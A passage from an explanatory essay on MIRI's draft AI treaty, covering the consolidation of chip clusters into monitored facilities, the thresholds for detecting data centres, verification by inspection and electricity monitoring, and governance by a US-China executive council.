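The book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) presents the same case for a general audience, and its website has a draft treaty with notes on implementation. Under the treaty, governments would bring every cluster larger than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips into declared, monitored facilities. Large data centres could stay in place under private ownership. Owners of smaller clusters might have to move them into larger buildings and use them remotely. Inspectors could then check what the chips were doing or confirm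 that they were off, and the coalition could destroy the chips if a country persisted in breaking the treaty.

According to the notes, data centres with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents are hard to hide, and intelligence services could probably find those with about 10,000. Sites with fewer than 100 chips might be quite difficult to find. One version would require the largest sites to be declared within 10 days and those above 10,000 chips within the 30 days after that.

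If Anyone Builds It defends this approach by estimating that secure monitoring built into chips would need two to five more years of development. Until then, it considers physical consolidation the only feasible option short of destroying the chips. Ansari likewise rates inspections and rough monitoring of electricity use as deployable now, and the chip-based mechanisms that treaties most need as among the least mature. Confirming that a large data centre is off is also easier than finding out what it is computing, because a meter can show that the power has stopped but can't distinguish AI training from a climate simulation.

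MIRI's plan gives an ordinary host country no veto over its partners' sites. The governments would agree on the prohibition in advance, and each would enforce it at home while the others checked that it did. An executive council, initially just the United States and China, would govern the agreement. Scher and colleagues limit the number of countries that must consent to changes so that the coalition can act quickly. A smaller country would have to rely on the two powers to keep their word and to punish others who did not. If the United States broke the agreement, inspectors might quickly notice that its data centres were running again, but the other members would have to respond with sanctions, export controls or sabotage, because nobody outside the country would have an off switch for the data centres.
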